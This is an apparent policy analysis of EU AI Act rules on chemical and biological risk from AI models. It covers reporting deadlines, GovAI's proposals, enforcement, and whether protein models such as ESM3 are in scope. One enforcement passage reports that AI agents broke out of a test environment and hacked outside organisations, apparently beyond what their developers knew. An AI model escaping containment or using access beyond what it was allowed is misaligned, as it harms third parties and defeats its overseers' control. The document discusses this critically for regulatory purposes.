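The Code sets no separate deadline for chemical or biological incidents. If someone used Tarn's advice to release a pathogen and people fell ill, the first report might not be due for 15 days. An outbreak that doubled every three days would grow 32-fold in that time. The deadlines are outer limits, and the commitment also requires reporting "without undue delay", so the provider could not properly wait until the last day while an outbreak spread. A shorter deadline for suspected CBRN incidents would still be an easy improvement.

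An event in which nobody gets hurt is more likely. Tarn might discover that a user had spent weeks getting round its filters for help with a toxin, and the police might arrest him before he made any. The chapter calls this a near miss. A near miss can require Tarn to review its framework and update its Model Report, which would inform the AI Office. But the deadlines in the table do not apply, even though a regulator trying to prevent a first attack would want to hear about such cases quickly.

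### GovAI's recommendations of October 2026

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, identifies several of the same weaknesses. Its writers include specialists in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. As SecureBio notes, GovAI belongs to the AI Office's CBRN consortium, so it is helping to build the system it criticises.

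The paper identifies three problems for the AI Office. Companies use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats, so their biological evaluations are hard to compare. They have mostly tested models as ordinary customers use them and have paid less consistent attention to other settings. The AI Office also cannot easily see how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying biological findings before and after release.

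The second problem is most serious for trusted-access programmes, which let vetted users do things with a model that others cannot. They are a good answer to the conflict between biosecurity and medical research, but they change the risk. If Tarn lets 500 laboratories use its model with weaker filters, tests on the public version no longer show what those users can get from it. Tarn also has to consider stolen accounts and vetted researchers with bad intentions.

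GovAI makes nine recommendations and names five priority areas. The table sets each priority beside the closest existing provision in the Code.

| GovAI's priority | What the Code already contains |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access | A duty to describe different versions of a model and how their risks and safeguards differ |
| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release | General duties to monitor models and report serious incidents, with no deadline for near misses |
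| Report how well safeguards perform against biological misuse | A duty to test safeguards under attack and report their limitations, with no common test |
| Match capability thresholds to named responses | A "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier |
| Report biological uplift in a standard format | A free choice among scores, tables and probabilities |

GovAI presents the recommendations as ways to meet requirements that the Code states only in general terms, and adds that some depend on further action by the AI Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code. Judging by the Code's text, providers could start on the first four priorities at once, since nothing in it prevents Tarn from evaluating its trusted-access programme or writing down exactly what it will do at each tier. No single company can create a common format for uplift, however. The AI Office could recommend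 one in guidance, but the Code expressly lets signatories choose how to express their estimates. A binding format would therefore probably need a revision of the Code, and a fixed deadline for reporting near misses probably would too.

If a standard format requires every company to report the same score, developers may train for that test, making the score less informative to the AI Office each year. A standard would work better if it covered how companies describe their methods, baselines and uncertainty, and allowed new tests.

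### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had held technical compliance dialogues with providers for a year before it gained its powers. The European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after 2 August. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission named CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. The list also included threats to fundamental rights, which are not among the Code's four mandatory risks.

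The AI Office took the first formal step within the month, by sending out requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is perhaps safer, because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and missing summaries of their training data. A separate set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

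The questions about outside evaluation and monitoring could well produce information about CBRN tests. But no published account of the requests mentions chemical or biological risk, and the Commission has not released the requests themselves.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, in describing the requests, called testing by external experts an obligation under the Act. That goes further than Article 55, as trade associations had argued during the drafting. The duty to use external experts is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code, so a company that has not signed it, such as Meta, could dispute her reading.

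The first real test of the rules came from incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to an earlier Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

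On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and what had happened in Europe. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

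These cases concern cyber offence and loss of control, but they matter for CBRN risk because of a dispute about whether the Act covers work done before a model goes on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage, and lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that it therefore doesn't apply to the incidents. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the question as unsettled.

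If the exemption is held to apply, the AI Office would have a weaker legal basis for acting on what happens inside a company before release. During that period, the company tests a version of the model without safeguards, and an employee could misuse the information it provides about pathogens or a thief could copy it. Signatories would still have promised to manage these risks, since the Code covers a model's whole life. But the promise would be hard to enforce, because the Commission cannot fine a company solely for breaking the Code.

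The incidents also showed how much the AI Office depends on what companies tell it. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A hacked organisation can discover the intrusion and complain, but when a user gets dangerous biological advice in a private conversation, there may be no victim until someone attempts an attack, and the provider's own monitoring may be the only warning.

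## Why specialised biological models largely escape the Code

The Code's duty to assess CBRN risk applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model that works only with proteins or genomes usually doesn't count as general-purpose, so the Code doesn't require its provider to assess that risk. This gap is awkward because the final Code covers help that makes an attack more harmful, and biosecurity specialists associate that kind of help more with biological models than with chatbots. Critics of the gap have focused on ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024.

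### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 is a model that handles protein sequence, structure and function. A user enters what they know, such as part of a sequence or keywords for a function, and leaves the rest blank. The model fills in the blanks and returns a sequence or 3D coordinates. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the preprint that introduced ESM3, reports that the model designed a new green fluorescent protein, a glowing molecule that biologists use as a marker.

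ESM3 is trained much like a chatbot. Both split their data into small units called tokens and learn to predict missing ones. But a chatbot learns from human writing and can discuss law, write a program or explain why a virus culture failed, while ESM3 cannot hold a conversation. In a 2024 GovAI blog post, *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead judged that novices were unlikely to use such tools successfully, because the tools require both scientific knowledge and programming skills. He was more concerned that some tools could make deadlier attacks possible, which would increase h in the formula n × p × h.

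EvolutionaryScale built ESM3 in three sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to the preprint, training the largest took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The table estimates the compute for the other two using a rough formula from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), 6 × parameters × training tokens, and assumes one pass over the 771 billion tokens reported in the preprint.

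| Size | How users get it | Estimate for one pass | Compared with 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | Free download for research | 6.5 × 10^21 | About 15 times below |
| 7 billion | EvolutionaryScale's servers | 3.2 × 10^22 | About 3 times below |
| 98 billion | EvolutionaryScale's servers | 4.5 × 10^23 (reported total 1.07 × 10^24) | Above; the reported total is about 11 times the threshold |

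The smaller models may have been trained on the data more than once, as the largest evidently was, but the smallest would have needed about 15 passes to reach 10^23. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), however, attributes the 1.07 × 10^24 figure to the smallest model. Only the largest clearly exceeds the first threshold in the EU rules.

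### Is it a general-purpose model?

Under paragraph 17 of the Commission's guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission first proposed 10^22 (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). It raised the threshold after deciding that its example models below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

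The largest ESM3 model passes the computing-power test, so the remaining question is whether it also passes the language test. Hopkins (2025), a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that it does. She points out that paragraph 17 does not say "human" language. The phrase "natural language" appears only in the guidelines' examples. In her view, ESM3 reads and writes the language of proteins, in which combinations of amino acids carry meaning as words do.

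A footnote she does not cite gives her argument some further support. In it, the Commission counts computer code as "text", although code is not human language in the ordinary sense, and biologists also write proteins as strings of letters.

The guidelines' reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. In paragraph 19 the Commission explains that it chose language because models that generate it can "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Computer code fits this explanation fairly well because people use it to describe almost any procedure, whereas a protein sequence describes only a protein. Chess players also record games as strings of letters and numbers that follow strict rules. If every such string were language, a chess model could qualify as general-purpose, yet the guidelines exclude a chess model trained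 with 10^24 FLOP. They also exclude a model of weather patterns or "physical systems", which is closer to ESM3 than a chess model is.

So Hopkins's reading is possible, but the Commission would have to change its reasoning to adopt it. Even then, the provider of a protein model could reply that the model lacks generality, whatever "language" means. The guidelines exclude a model that only transcribes speech, although it generates text, because it does one narrow job.

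Under paragraph 20, a model that fails the paragraph 17 test can "exceptionally" count as general-purpose if it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says the test is "not an absolute rule". Hopkins's second proposal is for the AI Office to explain when a biological model qualifies under paragraph 20.

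The case for treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model is stronger. It can generate new proteins, predict the shape of existing ones, find sequences that fit a given shape and suggest what a protein does. Recital 98 of the Act says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data through self-supervision at scale, should be considered to display significant generality. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. The guidelines also accept image generators as general-purpose models, although these usually have a narrower range of capabilities than language models.

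But all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. Recital 99 gives generators of text, audio, images and video as typical examples. Halstead thought it unclear whether the definition could cover even the more versatile biological tools, since they do far less than a model like GPT-4. Hopkins adds that biological models are easy to combine, because one model's output can be another's input. But that is true of many narrow programs, and the Act classifies each model by what it can do and treats ease of integration as a separate condition.

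*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, describes the EU's disclosure requirements for generative AI as including biological design tools, which is a broader claim than the guidelines support. A regulator could make an exception for the largest ESM3 model, but a tool that performs a single biological task would fail the generality test, however dangerous the task.

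### Does it carry systemic risk?

If the Commission accepted that the largest ESM3 is general-purpose, its provider would at first have only the basic duties of Article 53. It would have to assess CBRN risk only if the model also had systemic risk. The model's training used about a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

The Commission would therefore have to designate ESM3, which it has had the power to do since 2 August 2025. It would first have to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, one of which gives "biological sequences" as an example.

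It is unclear what "equivalent" means for a specialised model. ESM3 was at the frontier of protein design when it appeared, but it falls far short of the leading models across the full range of tasks a chatbot can do. Qureshi and colleagues take the example in Annex XIII as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind, which would favour judging a model by its strength in one field. But the example also fits a chatbot that handles genetic sequences as well as text, which would indisputably qualify as general-purpose.

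EvolutionaryScale's safety filters would probably not prevent designation. Under the guidelines, a provider contesting the 10^25 presumption cannot rely on the argument that its safeguards remove the systemic risk, and the same reasoning should apply to designation. Safeguards are considered later, as a way of managing the risk. EvolutionaryScale could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. It might also claim the transition period for older models, which runs until August 2027.

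### How ESM3 might help an attacker

Designation requires evidence about what the model can do, and the fullest attempt to supply it is a May 2026 paper by Qureshi and colleagues. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They then judged whether access to ESM3 could plausibly make each step easier, using the standard terms of British intelligence assessments, "likely", "realistic possibility" and "unlikely". They concluded that ESM3 could ease four steps, which they call design, build, learn and weaponisation.

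They argue that small improvements at several steps can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of seven independent steps. The chance of completing all seven is about 0.8 per cent. If a model raises the chance at four of the steps to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all seven roughly doubles, to about 1.6 per cent, even though the attacker could still fail at any step.

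The same calculation shows why the mapping cannot establish how large the danger is. If nearly everyone fails at one laboratory step, doubling an attacker's chances still leaves them very low. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats obtaining materials, getting access to a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step, and that their ratings are subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation and untested by experiment. Their paper gives the Commission a reason to investigate, but the Commission would need more evidence to defend a designation in court.

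The paper's mistake about computing power also matters here. Its analysis uses the 1.4-billion-parameter version because an attacker could most easily copy and run it. That version is well below 10^23 FLOP, while the version that passes the threshold runs on a company's servers, behind filters. For the model of greatest concern, the gap in the rules is therefore wider than the paper describes, and the paper's legal argument for closing that gap is weaker.

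### Proposals to close the gap

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count protein and DNA sequences as "language" (Hopkins) | Commission, in guidance | The model must still show generality |
| Define generality within biology (Hopkins; Qureshi and colleagues) | Commission, in guidance | Misses dangerous models that do only one thing |
| Designate ESM3 (Qureshi and colleagues) | Commission, by decision | Covers one case at a time and needs evidence |
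| Let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose (Qureshi and colleagues) | Parliament and Council | Slow |
| Add biological models to export controls (Qureshi and colleagues) | EU institutions | Does not stop misuse inside the EU |

Hopkins prefers guidance for the whole field because she expects case-by-case decisions to be uneven and to miss models that nobody brings to the AI Office's attention. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term step but would combine it with new guidelines. Neither of Hopkins's changes would by itself require anyone to assess a biological model such as ESM3 for misuse. ESM3 would still be below 10^25 FLOP, so under the present Act it would also have to be designated.

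Amending the Act fits the problem best, since it would let the Commission consider a biological model's dangers without first deciding whether protein sequences count as language. Qureshi and colleagues propose changing Article 51 for this purpose. Changing that article alone would probably not be enough, because the Act also defines systemic risk by reference to general-purpose models, and Article 55 imposes duties only on their providers.

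The Code would need some adjustment too. If the provider of a designated protein model signed the current Safety and Security chapter, it would have to assess all four mandatory risks, including the risk that its model manipulates people. It could address manipulation in a few lines, but the requirement shows that the drafters had mainly chatbots in mind.

### The case for leaving these models out

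Halstead accepts that biological tools may be more dangerous than chatbots but doubts that the same rules would work for them. Chatbots get more capable, and so riskier, as developers use more computing power to build them. He thinks this relationship is probably less reliable for biological tools, which vary much more. In 2024 he found only three publicly known biological models, including ESM3, above the 10^23 FLOP reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. A law that used that threshold would miss a small model with a dangerous speciality.

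Testing is a harder problem. Evaluators of a chatbot mostly check whether it gives novices information that experts already have. To find out whether a biological tool can design something worse than anything known, evaluators might have to produce the design and then make it in a laboratory to see whether it works. Halstead considers this too risky and too expensive. The Code's requirements for open-ended exploration and for tests with few safeguards could push evaluators to do it. He suggests that governments instead regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities. Such reviews would also be a sensible first step under the Act, so this objection is more about how to assess biological models than whether to assess them.

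Strict rules could also harm science. A few companies make the leading chatbots, but research groups in many countries make biological tools and usually publish them openly. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Commission's research service, analysed 480 biological AI systems and found one European institution, the Technical University of Munich, among the 20 largest developers worldwide. Strict rules would therefore fall mostly on foreign developers, who could withhold their models from European laboratories. Laboratories also benefit from open release. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (June 2026) reported that one of the newer ESM models had designed proteins that, in laboratory tests, bound to five disease targets in cancer and immunology.

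Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the Act's exemption for models developed solely for scientific research protects academic work. But she considers biological models potentially more dangerous because developers so often release them openly, and some of those developers could claim the exemption. Her proposals might then cover a company that keeps its model behind filters but not a university that openly releases a similar one.

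ESM3 has moved closer to that line. When it launched, Fortune (2024) reported that academics would get open versions free and that EvolutionaryScale also planned a commercial offering, so Hopkins had good grounds for placing the largest version outside the exemption. Three days after her article appeared, the company's team joined Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg founded (Gunderson Dettmer, *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*, 2025). The Act can apply to a free model only if the provider supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". Biohub's *ESM3* still directs users to a hosted interface and to Amazon's cloud service. The Commission has not said publicly whether offering ESM3 this way counts as commercial activity by a non-profit.

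Peppin and colleagues found that the evidence of harm is also uncertain, and Ruiz Serra and colleagues report that methods for assessing the misuse potential of these models are still being developed. These gaps are a good reason not to restrict every biological model heavily, but a weaker reason not to ask the developers of a few leading ones to look for risks, since somebody has to produce the missing evidence.

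Other controls may suit the danger better. Someone who designs a virus on a computer still needs its DNA, and Halstead would require companies that make DNA to order to screen every request. Screening works regardless of which model, if any, the customer used. But agents designed with future tools may resemble no known pathogen and could get past the screening.

Managed access is another option. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by NTI, note that many biological tools add little to the risk. They recommend fully open release only for tools with very low potential for misuse, and stricter checks on users as the risk rises. Developers can relax those checks somewhat if they keep the model on their own servers, where they can monitor its use. EvolutionaryScale already handled its larger models in roughly this way. But the framework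 is voluntary, so a developer with strong open-science principles can ignore it.

The Code reaches biological models indirectly. A general-purpose model that can operate specialised software could choose a biological tool, run it and explain the results to someone who could not use it alone. Its provider has to consider the model's access to tools when assessing CBRN risk. Halstead also expects developers to build single models that combine language with advanced biological abilities, and these would fall under the Act. The gap in coverage is widest when an expert uses a biological model directly.

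### No change to the rules so far

The Commission promised to review its guidelines when experience or technology made that necessary. In May 2026, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the 18 July 2025 version, with the same test for language. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* then said that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was "currently under review". A lower threshold could cover the computing power used to train ESM3, but it would not bring in a model that fails the general-purpose test. The review may instead raise the threshold, given the chairs' concern that hundreds of models would soon exceed it.

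The EU could also deal with biological models through the proposed European Biotech Act. The Commission opened a consultation on the Act on 4 August 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act*. It then proposed a regulation to strengthen the EU's biotechnology and biomanufacturing industries. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that initiatives like this one could include a duty to assess the risks of biological AI tools, but do not identify such a duty in the proposal. They also note that the EU's export-control list does not currently include the weights of biological models. Adding them would help with unreleased models, but an export licence cannot recall weights that anyone can already download.
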